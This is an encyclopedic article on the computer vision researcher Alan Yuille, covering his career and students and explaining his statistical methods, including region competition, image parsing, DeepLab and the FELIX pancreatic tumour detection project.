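# Alan Yuille: from theoretical physics at Cambridge to computer vision at Johns Hopkins

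## Career, collaborators, students and honours

Alan Yuille (born in London in 1955) is an English scientist who works on computer vision, the attempt to make machines infer facts about the world from images. He is Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of Computational Cognitive Science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He trained as a theoretical physicist under Stephen Hawking at Cambridge and changed fields in 1982. Other researchers know him for treating vision as a problem of statistical inference, for two prize-winning methods of analysing images, region competition and image parsing, and as a co-author of DeepLab, a system that labels every pixel of a photograph. He also works on detecting pancreatic cancer in CT scans, and in 2018 he co-wrote a much-discussed opinion paper on the limits of deep networks.

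### What a vision system has to do

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour. A vision system has to infer from those numbers which objects are present, what shape they have and how far away they are. People do this so easily that the difficulty is hard to notice. Projection onto a flat image discards depth and mixes the effects of shape, surface colour and lighting, so a single image fits many different scenes. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, illustrate this with a picture of a circle. The circle could be the outline of a ball, a plate facing the viewer or a cone seen from its base, yet people tend to see a ball.

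Probability theory offers an account of how they might do so. Write W for a state of the world and I for the image. The prior, P(W), is how probable that state is before anyone sees the image. The likelihood, P(I|W), is how probable the image is if the world is in that state. The posterior, P(W|I), is how probable the state is once the image is in view. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(W|I) = P(I|W) P(W) / P(I)

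The term P(I) is the same for every candidate scene, so it can be ignored when comparing them. Suppose the image shows a circle, and that plates are twice as common as balls but look circular from only about one direction in twenty, which gives a plate a likelihood of 0.05. A ball looks circular from every direction, so its likelihood is 1. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior makes the ball ten times as probable as the plate, even though plates are more common, because a plate produces a circular image only from an unusual viewpoint.

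A system must then choose an answer. Some errors are often worse than others, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian rather than braking for a shadow. Bayes decision theory, the framework that Yuille and Kersten use for the whole field, therefore includes a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error. The best rule is the one with the lowest expected loss. If all errors are equally bad, that rule chooses the state with the highest posterior probability.

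Most current systems use a deep network, a neural network with many layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. During training, an algorithm shows the network many images with known answers and adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, to reduce the average loss. Such a network usually learns the posterior directly, without a separate prior or likelihood. Yuille and Kersten grant that the best decision depends only on the posterior, so the prior and likelihood are arguably unnecessary. But they argue that when data are scarce, these two can be easier to model than the posterior.

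Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are shared collections of test images with correct answers and an agreed way of scoring. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so a high score is weaker evidence of how well a system will perform on images from elsewhere. Yuille and Kersten note that algorithms generally perform poorly when the source changes much.

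### From quantum gravity to vision

Yuille took a BA in mathematics at Cambridge in 1976 and stayed for a doctorate under Hawking, with a thesis called *Topics in Quantum Gravity*. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of a smooth space and time, while quantum theory describes matter and the other forces through probabilities. Quantum gravity is the search for one theory that covers both, which physicists need to describe the interior of black holes and the beginning of the universe. Hawking had already shown a connection between the two theories by discovering that black holes have an entropy, which Perry, Thorne and other colleagues count among his main achievements in a memoir of him (2020). In a 2014 interview that survives in English as a rough machine translation, Alibaba Cloud's *Hawking disciples*, Yuille called the subject abstract and very hard, and said that thirty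 years later nobody seemed to have had much success in joining the two theories.

The dates of Yuille's posts here follow *Alan Yuille*, a profile by the IEEE Computer Society, which later gave him an award. The profile dates his PhD to 1980 and his move to the Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute to 1995. A shorter biography, *Alan L. Yuille*, gives 1981 and 1996.

After Cambridge, Yuille spent a year doing postdoctoral work in physics at the University of Texas at Austin and the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. In 1982 he joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a research scientist in computer vision and theoretical neuroscience.

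David Marr, who died in 1980, had been based at the laboratory. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had proposed that researchers study vision at three levels: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the brain tissue or hardware that runs the algorithm. According to Yuille and Kersten, the first of these, the computational level, appealed to people who wanted theories of both human and machine vision without dealing with the underlying biology. Yuille has worked on both human and machine vision ever since.

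During these years Yuille worked with Norberto Grzywacz on how a viewer recovers motion from a sequence of images. Points in one image can be matched to points in the next in many ways, and their theory selects the matching in which things move slowly and neighbouring points move alike. He also worked with Christof Koch on algorithms that networks of neurons in the early visual cortex could plausibly run. Yuille and Kersten class that work under mean field theory, a technique from statistical physics that replaces the many interactions in a system with their average effect.

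### Harvard and San Francisco

Yuille moved to Harvard's Division of Applied Sciences as a postdoctoral researcher in 1986, becoming an assistant professor in 1988 and an associate professor in 1992. With James J. Clark he wrote *Data Fusion for Sensory Information Processing Systems* (1990), on how a system should combine several sources of evidence about the same scene, such as shading, motion and the difference between the two eyes' views. In the simplest case, where the cues are statistically independent and their errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more reliable cue. Clark and Yuille called this weak coupling. When cues depend on one another, a simple average is not enough and the system needs strong coupling.

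He edited *Active Vision* (1992) with Andrew Blake. One chapter covers the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his group, whose automated cars steered by finding the edges of the road and of other vehicles in camera images. Yuille and Kersten say these cars drove 1,000 kilometres on the autobahn. A third book, *Two- and Three-Dimensional Patterns of the Face* (1999), came out after he had left Harvard. His co-authors included the mathematician David Mumford and Peter Hallinan, with whom he had already published on finding facial features in images.

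From 1995 to 2002 he was a senior scientist at the Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute in San Francisco. His closest collaborator there was James Coughlan, who had been his doctoral student at Harvard. The publication list in the institute's *Alan Yuille* reflects their interests: the limit on how well any method can detect an edge, how much general knowledge about objects helps a search, and which ambiguities of lighting and viewpoint no algorithm can resolve from the image alone. Scott Konishi and Song-Chun Zhu co-wrote several of the papers. In "Manhattan World" (2003), Coughlan and Yuille used the fact that streets and buildings mostly follow three directions at right angles to let a program work out the camera's orientation from one photograph.

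Yuille has also worked with Daniel Kersten, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. They wrote together on perception as inference in 1998 and were still doing so in 2026. Kersten's "ball in a box" demonstration illustrates their shared interest. In two films, a ball follows the same path across the picture, and only the movement of its shadow differs. Viewers see the ball slide along the floor in one film and rise into the air in the other. They evidently infer a three-dimensional arrangement that would explain the shadow.

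Yuille co-founded Blindsight, a company that, like Smith-Kettlewell, was concerned with blindness. He told TechNode (2014), a news site on Chinese technology, that it began as a part-time job while he was a research fellow with plenty of free time, and that it was fun to do something "real" after years of academic work. The company aimed to locate and read signs, such as street names, office door plates and supermarket aisle signs. The grant summary in Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award* lists $100,000 from the US National Eye Institute for a first phase in 2000, and an award of about $1.48 million. The first phase dealt mainly with text in one colour on a background of another, to keep the task manageable.

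Mark Nitzberg, who led the grant, was Blindsight's founding chief executive, according to the business directory The Org. Amazon later bought the company. Nitzberg then directed computer vision products at A9.com, an Amazon subsidiary. He is now executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his profile at the research organisation FAR.AI.

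### Los Angeles and Baltimore

In 2002 Yuille became a full professor of statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with joint appointments in psychology, psychiatry and computer science. He also held a part-time post at Korea University through South Korea's World Class University programme. Song-Chun Zhu, a colleague in the UCLA statistics department, had been publishing with Yuille since the mid-1990s, and both of Yuille's major paper prizes are for work with Zhu.

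Yuille collaborated with researchers across the fields of his joint appointments. In 2006 he wrote a survey of probabilistic models of thought with the cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Joshua Tenenbaum. In 2008 he published work with Hongjing Lu, Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak and others on how people learn what causes what. That year he also published work with Jason Corso and a group of medical researchers on outlining brain tumours in scans.

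Johns Hopkins named Yuille a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor in 2015, and he arrived in January 2016. The chairs are funded by a $350 million gift made in 2013 by Michael Bloomberg, a graduate of the university and then mayor of New York. Most of the gift pays for fifty new professorships for people whose work crosses disciplines, according to a Johns Hopkins release on Newswise. Yuille therefore has appointments in two schools, in the department of cognitive science in arts and sciences and the department of computer science in engineering.

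He directs a research group there called Computational Cognition, Vision, and Learning (CCVL). The group says its priority is mathematical models of vision and cognition, mainly for use in artificial systems. The models are also meant to serve as theories of biological vision that experiments can test. Practical applications include helping disabled people and reading medical images.

He was still publishing in 2026. Besides the overview with Kersten, ML Anthology's *Yuille, Alan* lists a 2026 paper on ReVision, which uses an explicit three-dimensional model of motion to improve artificially generated video. Liang-Chieh Chen, the first author of DeepLab, is a co-author. Yuille has also written often with Cihang Xie in recent years, including work in 2025 on learning from unlabelled video and on faster network designs.

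### Students

Coughlan's career stayed closest to Yuille's early work. According to his curriculum vitae (Coughlan, 2024), he received a doctorate in physics from Harvard in 1998, with a thesis under Yuille on efficient ways of finding deformable shapes in images. He then spent four years as Yuille's postdoctoral fellow at Smith-Kettlewell and has stayed at the institute since. He is now a senior scientist there and has directed its engineering research centre on blindness and low vision since 2022. His systems have used a phone camera to find pedestrian crossings, read barcodes and guide people through buildings by their signs.

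Leo Zhu, also known as Long Zhu, completed his doctorate with Yuille at UCLA in 2008 and went to MIT as a postdoctoral fellow. In 2012 he founded Yitu Technology in Shanghai with a school friend, Chenxi Lin, who had been a technology director at Alibaba. The company sells face and vehicle recognition, and its first customers were police forces, who used it to identify suspects and trace traffic violations. According to TechNode, Zhu said the system could pick one face out of hundreds of millions.

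In December 2014 Yuille travelled to Shanghai to teach a short course at Zhu's invitation. He told interviewers that ten years earlier many of his students had wanted to become professors, but now the best of them wanted to start companies. He thought the timing was good because research had come much closer to practical use in the previous five years. TechNode also asked him about Hawking's recent warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Yuille did not address extinction, but he thought the worry was an old one. He recalled a speech some thirty years earlier, from the time when Hawking took up the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, in which Hawking suggested that machines might one day replace theoretical physicists.

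Neurotree, an academic family tree maintained by volunteers, lists other names in its entry *Alan Yuille*. Russell Epstein was his graduate student at Harvard from 1991 to 1996. At UCLA, Yuille supervised Songfeng Zheng (who finished in 2008), Xingyao Ye (2012) and Roozbeh Mottaghi (2013), and Corso and Lu worked with him as postdoctoral researchers. He still takes doctoral students. Yu-Cheng Chou, who began a PhD in computer science in 2023, names him as adviser in *Yu-Cheng Chou*.

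### Honours

Yuille's first recognition came in 1988, when "The Motion Coherence Theory", his paper with Grzywacz, received an honourable mention at the International Conference on Computer Vision, one of the field's main meetings. In 2003 he won the conference's best paper award, the Marr Prize, named after David Marr, with Zhuowen Tu, Xiangrong Chen and Song-Chun Zhu for "Image Parsing". The paper used one procedure to divide an image into regions and recognise the objects in it. Two other papers also won that year, according to the Computer Vision Foundation.

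The same conference gives the Helmholtz Prize to papers that have proved influential ten or more years after they appeared there. "Region Competition", by Zhu, Tai Sing Lee and Yuille, was one of eleven papers to receive it in 2013. UCLA Newsroom said the paper won for linking statistical models of images with partial differential equations, which can describe how a boundary moves as it closes in on an object.

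Yuille has received two honours for his work as a whole. The engineers' association IEEE made him a Fellow in 2009. The citation, reproduced in the author database entry *Alan L. Yuille*, covers computer and biological vision, medical image processing and "computational theories of cognition". In 2022 its Computer Society gave him the Edward J. McCluskey Technical Achievement Award for his work on computer vision through Bayesian methods, learning and optimisation. The society's profile of him lists more than 75,000 citations and an h-number of 119, meaning that 119 of his papers have at least 119 citations each.

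## Vision as statistical inference: his methods before deep learning

Before deep networks, most of Yuille's methods combined an energy function with a procedure for minimising it. An energy function scores each possible interpretation of an image, and the score is low if the interpretation fits the image and is plausible in its own right. The interpretation with the lowest score is the answer.

### Energy and probability

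The term comes from physics, where a system that cools slowly tends to settle into its state of lowest energy. Physicists use the Gibbs distribution to calculate how probable each state is. For an interpretation W of an image I, it reads:

P(W|I) = exp(−βE(W, I)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is the inverse of the temperature. Lower energy always means higher probability, and β determines how much higher. If two interpretations have energies of 2 and 3, the first is 2.7 times as probable as the second when β is 1, and 148 times as probable when β is 5. *A Common Framework for Image Segmentation* (Geiger and Yuille, 1991) describes 1/β as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

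With β set to 1, combining this formula with Bayes' theorem gives:

E(W, I) = −log P(I|W) − log P(W) + constant

The energy is therefore low when the likelihood and the prior are high, so minimising it means maximising the posterior. Yuille and Kersten point out that some early theories of vision fit this pattern in hindsight. For example, Marr and Poggio's 1976 method for matching the two eyes' views in effect minimised an energy with two terms. One required matched pixels to have similar features and acts as a likelihood, while the other required depth to vary smoothly and acts as a prior.

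Geiger and Yuille studied how to remove noise from an image without blurring its edges. Their method takes a noisy image and produces a smoothed image and a map of edges. It minimises an energy with three terms. The first is the squared difference between the noisy and smoothed images, which amounts to assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. The second penalises changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, except across an edge. The third penalises each edge, since otherwise the program could put edges everywhere.

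An image of 100 by 100 pixels, with an optional edge at each one, has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible edge maps, too many for any computer to try. Random sampling can explore them, but it is slow. Mean field theory is a faster method that physicists developed for systems such as magnets, where each atom affects its neighbours. It replaces each edge variable, which was either 0 or 1, with an average value in between. The program starts at a high temperature, where the solution is often easier to compute, and updates the solution as the temperature falls.

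Geiger and Yuille showed that several existing methods were effectively equivalent to the mean field method. The method was fast, but it could settle on a wrong answer. Even for the simple problem of picking the largest number in a list, they could not guarantee that the mean field equations would lead to the correct solution.

The technique comes from statistical physics, which studies the collective behaviour of large numbers of particles. Yuille's thesis was in a different branch of physics.

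### Slow and smooth motion

Yuille and Grzywacz published their theory of motion perception in *Nature* in 1988 and analysed its mathematics in *The Motion Coherence Theory* (1988). The theory takes local measurements of movement as its input, and these are ambiguous. When a viewer watches a long straight edge through a small hole, only movement at right angles to the edge is visible, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in view. For example, an edge tilted at 45 degrees and moving right at 10 pixels per frame looks the same through the hole as if it were moving at right angles to its length at 7.1 pixels per frame.

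The output is a velocity for every point in the image, including points with no measurement. In outline, the energy of a set of velocities v is:

E(v) = Σ (measured motion − motion predicted by v)² + λ × (penalty for speed and for variation in velocity)

The number λ sets how much weight the prior has relative to the measurements. For the single tilted edge, the penalty on speed selects the slowest motion that fits, which is 7.1 pixels per frame at right angles to the edge. If the edge belongs to a square, the other sides supply different measurements. The penalty on variation then favours one velocity for the whole square, and only the true velocity fits all the sides.

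Shimon Ullman had proposed a preference for slow motion in 1979. Yuille and Grzywacz added smoothness in a more general form than earlier theories, and they showed that some of those theories were approximations to theirs. Their model covers both short-range motion, in which things shift slightly between images, and long-range motion, in which they jump further. A companion paper by Grzywacz, Smith and Yuille compared the theory in detail with findings from psychophysical experiments on human perception.

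The theory gives wrong answers when its assumptions are false, as with the single edge in the example. Where two objects slide past each other, it tends to blend their velocities at the border. Errors are not always a fault in a theory of human vision, since people also misjudge the speed and direction of some very simple moving patterns.

### Deformable templates

Smoothness is a very general assumption, and a program that looks for an eye in a photograph needs more specific knowledge. In *Feature extraction from faces using deformable templates*, Yuille, Hallinan and Cohen (1992) supplied this knowledge as an adjustable line drawing, with a circle for the iris and two parabolas for the eyelids. Three numbers fix the circle's position and radius, and six more fix the position, width and tilt of the eyelids and the height of each. Two further points mark the centres of the whites.

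The program first finds the photograph's edges, valleys (dark areas) and peaks (bright areas). The energy is low when the circle covers a valley, the curves lie along edges and the whites fall on peaks. Starting from a rough position, the program adjusts the numbers in small steps that lower the energy. According to the tutorial *Deformable Templates For Eye Detection*, only the valley term acts at first, and it pulls the template towards the iris. The final numbers give the eye's position and shape. Yuille, Hallinan and Cohen showed their templates finding and tracking eyes and mouths in real images.

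The usual problem is a local minimum, a setting with lower energy than any nearby setting but not the lowest overall. A template that starts near an eyebrow may settle there because every small move makes the fit worse. In *An energy minimization process for extracting eye feature based on deformable template*, Tan and Zhang tried to avoid this by locating the iris first, then adjusting the lids, and finally using all the terms together.

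In a 1991 article, *Deformable Templates for Face Recognition*, Yuille divided the design of a template into a geometric model, which describes the object's shape, and an imaging model, which describes how that shape will appear in a picture. The geometry is straightforward for many objects, and he suggested that designers could draw on the experience of artists. The imaging model is often much harder to design because an object's appearance depends on the lighting, which is usually unknown. Most measures of fit also fail when another object or a deep shadow hides part of the target.

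### Region competition

Segmentation, the division of an image into regions, requires a method that works without knowing which objects are present. Zhu, Lee and Yuille (1995) presented one in *Region Competition*, which later won the Helmholtz Prize, and Zhu and Yuille (1996) published a journal version under the same title. The method gives each region its own probability model. In the simplest case, this is a bell curve of brightness values, with a mean and a standard deviation.

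For M regions R₁ to R_M, where αᵢ stands for the parameters of region i, the energy is:

E = Σᵢ [ (μ/2) × length of the boundary of Rᵢ − Σ log P(I(x)|αᵢ) + λ ]

The inner sum runs over the pixels x in region i. The μ term penalizes long, ragged boundaries and has a factor of one half because two regions share each boundary. The log-likelihood term favors regions whose models predict their pixels well. The λ term adds a fixed penalty for each region. Without it, the program could give every pixel its own region.

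Calculus then shows how to move a boundary so that the energy falls as fast as possible. Where regions A and B meet, the boundary moves outwards from A at a speed of:

log P(I(x)|α_A) − log P(I(x)|α_B) − μκ

The curvature κ is positive where A bulges into B, so the last term flattens bulges. The other two terms produce the competition between the regions, in which A expands if its model gives the pixel on the boundary a higher probability than B's model does, and shrinks otherwise.

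Suppose region A has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and region B has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 20. A pixel on the boundary has a brightness of 118. Leaving out a constant common to both regions, the log-likelihoods are:

A: −log 10 − (118 − 100)² / (2 × 10²) = −2.30 − 1.62 = −3.92

B: −log 20 − (118 − 140)² / (2 × 20²) = −3.00 − 0.61 = −3.60

The pixel goes to B even though its brightness of 118 is nearer to A's mean. That brightness is 1.8 standard deviations from A's mean but only 1.1 from B's. If smoothness is ignored, pixels with a brightness between about 57 and 117 are assigned to A, and all others to B. Even a very dark pixel of brightness 50 goes to B, because B's wider spread makes extreme values less surprising.

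Tony Chan and Luminita Vese's widely used 2001 method compares only the means, so it would normally assign the pixel of brightness 118 to A. *Extracting man-made objects from remote sensing images via fast level set evolutions* (2014) describes that method as a special case of Zhu and Yuille's equation.

The full procedure starts with many small seed regions. The program estimates each region's parameters from the pixels inside it, moves the boundaries and re-estimates the parameters. It merges neighbouring regions if that lowers the energy. The procedure combines the older techniques of "snakes", curves that close in on an object's outline, and region growing, which starts from a seed and adds similar pixels around it.

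The energy can also be interpreted in terms of data compression. A model that gives a pixel a high probability can store it in a short code, so each pixel is assigned to the region whose model gives it the shortest code. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) explains the method this way, but criticizes Zhu and Yuille for treating compression merely as a trick for getting good segmentations.

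Zhu and Yuille demonstrated the algorithm on greyscale, colour and textured images. Their colour model discounted shadows, so a shadow across a surface did not have to split it into two regions. They proved that the algorithm always reaches a local minimum, but this may not be the best segmentation, and different seeds can give different results. The method also does not represent objects, so it is likely to divide a person in a white shirt and black trousers into at least two regions.

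### Image parsing

*Image Parsing* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2003) addressed this limitation by combining segmentation with the recognition of faces and text. It won the Marr Prize, and Tu, Chen and colleagues (2011) give the details in a longer chapter. The method divides a photograph, often of a city street, into regions so that every pixel belongs to exactly one region. It assigns each region one of 66 types: three kinds of generic pattern (constant brightness, texture and shading), faces, and 62 characters (the ten digits and the letters in upper and lower case).

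The method uses two kinds of model. Bottom-up detectors run quickly over the image and suggest where faces, letters and boundaries might be. A top-down generative model gives the probability of the whole image under any complete interpretation. The detectors may contradict one another, but the generative model has to account for every pixel once.

The program starts with a rough interpretation, for example four regions with random properties, and repeatedly proposes a change. It can add or remove a face, add or remove a character, split or merge regions, change a region's type, or shift a boundary by a version of region competition. The detectors guide many of these proposals. For all changes except boundary shifts, the program decides whether to move from interpretation W to W′ by calculating an acceptance probability:

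min{1, [P(W′|I) Q(W|W′)] / [P(W|I) Q(W′|W)]}

Q(W′|W) is the probability of proposing the move from W to W′, and Q(W|W′) is the probability of proposing the reverse. Suppose the new interpretation is three times as probable as the old one, but the program is six times as likely to propose the change as its reverse. It accepts the change with probability 3/6, or one half. This correction stops the detectors' proposals from biasing the result. The program sometimes accepts a change to a less probable interpretation, which helps it escape local minima. In theory, if it runs for long enough, it visits interpretations in proportion to their posterior probability.

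Tu and colleagues tested the detectors on their own and found that no threshold eliminated both misses and false alarms. In 162 images, a strict threshold for faces gave 65 false alarms and missed 26 faces. The loosest threshold missed only one face but gave 7,542 false alarms. For text in 35 images, loosening the threshold cut misses from 27 to 5 but raised false alarms from 118 to 1,879.

The full system corrected some of these mistakes. It rejected faces and text falsely detected in vegetation because the generic patterns explained those pixels better. The text detector missed an isolated "9" at every threshold because it was trained only on strings of text. The full system first treated the digit as a shaded region and later reclassified it as a "9". In another image, a woman wore dark glasses, which the face model would have tried to fit as eyes. The system treated the glasses as shading,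 so the face model only had to explain the rest of her face.

These results come from a small number of example images. Tu and colleagues did not publish error counts for the full system to compare with those of the detectors, so it is unclear how much the system improved on them on average. The system typically took 10 to 20 minutes per image on a Pentium IV computer, although they expected better search methods to cut this to well under a minute. The only objects it could recognise were faces and characters. They doubted that a detector could easily find something as variable as a cheetah, and suggested building such objects from smaller regions instead.

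Image parsing is an example of analysis by synthesis, which means interpreting an image by finding the scene that would generate it. One advantage is that researchers can inspect what the system has inferred. Tu and colleagues generated new images from its final interpretations, which showed what the models had captured and missed. In *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille and Kersten (2006) discuss the approach as a theory of human vision, but note that Bayesian inference does not strictly require it, since a program can estimate a posterior probability without generating an image.

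### The missing likelihoods

The main weakness of this work was the likelihood, P(I|W). A method that chooses the most probable interpretation depends on how well its formulas describe real images, and the formulas of the time were crude. The texture model in image parsing, for instance, counts how many pixels have each brightness and ignores where they are, so shuffling the pixels of a leafy hedge would not change the probability that the model gives them. Tu and colleagues acknowledged that very realistic images would require more sophisticated models. Yuille, Coughlan and Kersten (1998) had already discussed how hard it was to quantify the statistics of real-world images.

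In their 2026 overview, Yuille and Kersten say that researchers could design plausible likelihoods and priors for some separate tasks, such as judging depth using two eyes, but that until recently this was not practical for recognising objects, let alone reconstructing whole scenes. They name one exception, SMPL, a model of the shape and pose of the human body. The lack of realistic models also affected research on human vision. Psychologists comparing people with an "ideal observer", a calculation of the best performance possible on a task, usually had to generate the test images from simple models.

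The results were encouraging where researchers could learn the probabilities from data. Konishi, Yuille, Coughlan and Zhu (2003) measured the distributions of simple image filters' responses at edges and elsewhere, and used them to detect edges. Yuille and Kersten say that this approach made it easy to adapt a detector trained on house interiors to pictures of the countryside. But an edge filter produces only a few numbers at each point, while a likelihood for whole objects has to cover every pixel and how the pixels depend on one another. Researchers lacked the tools to learn such a likelihood even after large collections of labelled photographs became available, so they trained deep networks to estimate the posterior directly.

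## Deep networks that label pixels: DeepLab and pancreatic cancer scans

Deep networks had their first great success in image classification, where the network gives one label to a whole photograph. Semantic segmentation requires a label, such as "dog" or "road", for every pixel. A network designed for classification does this badly because it discards most of the information about where things are.

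Such networks are mostly convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. Between some layers the network also downsamples, for example by keeping only the largest value in each block of two by two. This helps classification, because the label should stay the same if a dog moves a few pixels to the left. But five such steps shrink the grid by a factor of 32 in each direction. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16, in which each cell stands for 1,024 pixels, so small details such as a dog's tail can easily disappear.

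Chen, Papandreou and colleagues used DeepLab to address the problem in *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (2014). The five authors were Liang-Chieh Chen and Yuille, both then at UCLA, George Papandreou, Iasonas Kokkinos and Kevin Murphy. A note in the paper credits Chen and Papandreou with equal contributions but does not list what each author did. The same five published an improved version in *DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016).

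### Atrous convolution

DeepLab starts from a network that can already classify photographs. The first version used VGG-16, a public network with 16 layers. Chen and his co-authors removed its last two downsampling steps, so that it produced scores every 8 pixels instead of every 32. However, the later filters had learned their weights on a coarser grid, and on the finer one they would cover too small an area. The solution was to space the weights out, which is called atrous convolution, from the French *trous* ("holes"). Other researchers call it dilated convolution. For a one-dimensional input x and a filter w, the output at position i is:

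y[i] = Σₖ x[i + r·k] w[k]

The rate r is the spacing between samples. With a filter of three weights, numbered −1, 0 and 1, and a rate of 1, which is ordinary convolution, y[10] combines x[9], x[10] and x[11]. At a rate of 2, it combines x[8], x[10] and x[12].

A filter that is k weights wide spans k + (k − 1)(r − 1) positions at rate r. A 3×3 filter at rate 12 therefore spans 25×25 positions but has only 9 weights, whereas an ordinary filter of that size would need 625. Engineers had developed the technique for signal processing, and a few groups had used it in neural networks before DeepLab.

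In one layer, Chen and his co-authors replaced 7×7 filters at rate 4 with 3×3 filters at rate 12, and reduced the number of filters. The network shrank from 134.3 million weights to 20.5 million and trained more than three times as fast, with no loss of accuracy. Removing every downsampling step would still have required too much computation, so DeepLab enlarges its final grid eightfold by interpolation. This is adequate because the scores vary smoothly across the image.

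Objects also appear at different sizes. A filter wide enough for a distant car may cover only the door of a nearby one. The 2016 version therefore applies 3×3 filters in parallel at rates 6, 12, 18 and 24, which span 13, 25, 37 and 49 positions, and combines their results. Chen and colleagues called this atrous spatial pyramid pooling.

### The conditional random field

The network's scores show roughly where an object is, but its outline is blurred. DeepLab sharpens it with a conditional random field (CRF), a probability model that labels all the pixels jointly. As in Yuille's earlier methods, the answer is the labelling x with the lowest energy:

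E(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The unary term, θᵢ(xᵢ), is −log P(xᵢ), where P(xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to label xᵢ at pixel i. The pairwise term, θᵢⱼ, is zero if pixels i and j have the same label. If their labels differ, it is:

w₁ exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|² / 2σ_α² − |Iᵢ − Iⱼ|² / 2σ_β²) + w₂ exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|² / 2σ_γ²)

Here p is a pixel's position and I is its colour. The first part penalises different labels for pixels that are close together and similar in colour, while the second depends only on distance. The researchers choose the weights w and widths σ.

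Suppose w₁ is 4, w₂ is 3, σ_α is 50, σ_β is 5 and σ_γ is 3, and two pixels lie 10 pixels apart. Giving them different labels adds 3.9 to the energy if they have the same colour, but 0.01 if their colours differ by 20 units. If the network gives one of these pixels a probability of 0.6 for "background" and 0.4 for "dog", the unary terms for those labels are 0.51 and 0.92. Changing the pixel's label from "background" to "dog" therefore adds 0.41 to the energy, but removes the 3.9 for differing from a pixel of the same colour at that distance that is already labelled "dog". As a result, labels tend to spread across areas of similar colour and stop where the colour changes.

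Older CRFs usually linked only neighbouring pixels, and researchers used them to smooth speckled output from weak classifiers. A deep network's output is already too smooth, and more smoothing could erase thin parts of an object. DeepLab instead uses a fully connected CRF, which Philipp Krähenbühl and Vladlen Koltun had proposed in 2011. It links every pixel to every other, or about 17.6 billion pairs in an image of 500 by 375 pixels. DeepLab finds an approximate solution in about half a second by combining a fast filtering method with mean field theory, which Geiger and Yuille had applied to edges in 1991.

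### Benchmark scores and later versions

Chen and his co-authors tested DeepLab on PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark with 20 object classes and a background class. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the classes. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%.

The first DeepLab paper reported 71.6% on the test images, 7.2 points ahead of the next best method. The 2016 version reached 79.7%, then the highest score on the benchmark. It used ResNet-101, a newer and much deeper classification network. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each addition on a separate set of validation images:

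| System | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 with atrous convolution | 68.7% |
| + each image processed at three sizes | 71.3% |
| + prior training on COCO, another labelled collection | 73.3% |
| + random rescaling of training images | 74.9% |
| + atrous spatial pyramid pooling | 76.4% |
| + fully connected CRF | 77.7% |

The parallel filters and the CRF together accounted for 2.8 points of the improvement. About 6 points came from more training data and from processing images at several sizes, which other groups were also doing.

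The CRF had become less useful as the networks improved. It added 2.6 points to a version built on VGG-16 with the same parallel filters, but only 1.3 to the best system built on ResNet-101. Along object edges, ResNet-101 alone was almost as accurate as VGG-16 with a CRF. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, then dropped the CRF. Their DeepLabv3 scored 79.8% on the validation images without the COCO training. They attributed the gain mainly to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, and to a better way of combining scales. With COCO training, it reached 85.7% on the test images.

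The 2016 system had also failed to capture the thin parts of objects such as bicycles and chairs, and the CRF could not recover them. The 2016 paper suggested adding a decoder, a set of layers that restores detail from earlier, finer grids. *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) added one in DeepLabv3+, which reached 89.0%, again without a CRF.

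Yuille did not co-author DeepLabv3 or DeepLabv3+, which came entirely from researchers at Google, but he did co-author two later papers. In *Auto-DeepLab*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a program to search for a good network design instead of designing one by hand. In *MaX-DeepLab*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) addressed panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, so that two adjacent dogs get separate regions. Their network uses a transformer, a design in which distant parts of the input can influence one another directly, and outputs a set of regions with their class labels. It set a record on the COCO benchmark.

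More recent models such as SAM and MedSAM are promptable, meaning that a user marks an object with a point or a box and the model outlines it. *Report Supervision* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Yuille co-wrote, points out that this is of limited help in finding tumours, because someone must notice a tumour before marking it.

### FELIX

Pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer, kills about 466,000 people a year. Doctors usually find it too late to operate. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image. In that image, an early tumour may be small and only slightly brighter or darker than the tissue around it. Bassi and colleagues cite research in which radiologists missed more than half of small pancreatic tumours at first reading. Yuille and Kersten note that human vision did not evolve for this task.

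FELIX is a Johns Hopkins project to detect these tumours automatically. It began in 2016 and is named after a luck potion in the Harry Potter books, according to Let's Win's *Felix 2.0 Builds Upon Artificial Intelligence Earlier Detection Successes* (2024). The radiologist Elliot Fishman leads it, and the Lustgarten Foundation, a charity for pancreatic cancer research, funds it. Its main paper lists Yuille and Fishman as corresponding authors, and the cancer geneticist Bert Vogelstein is one of the many co-authors.

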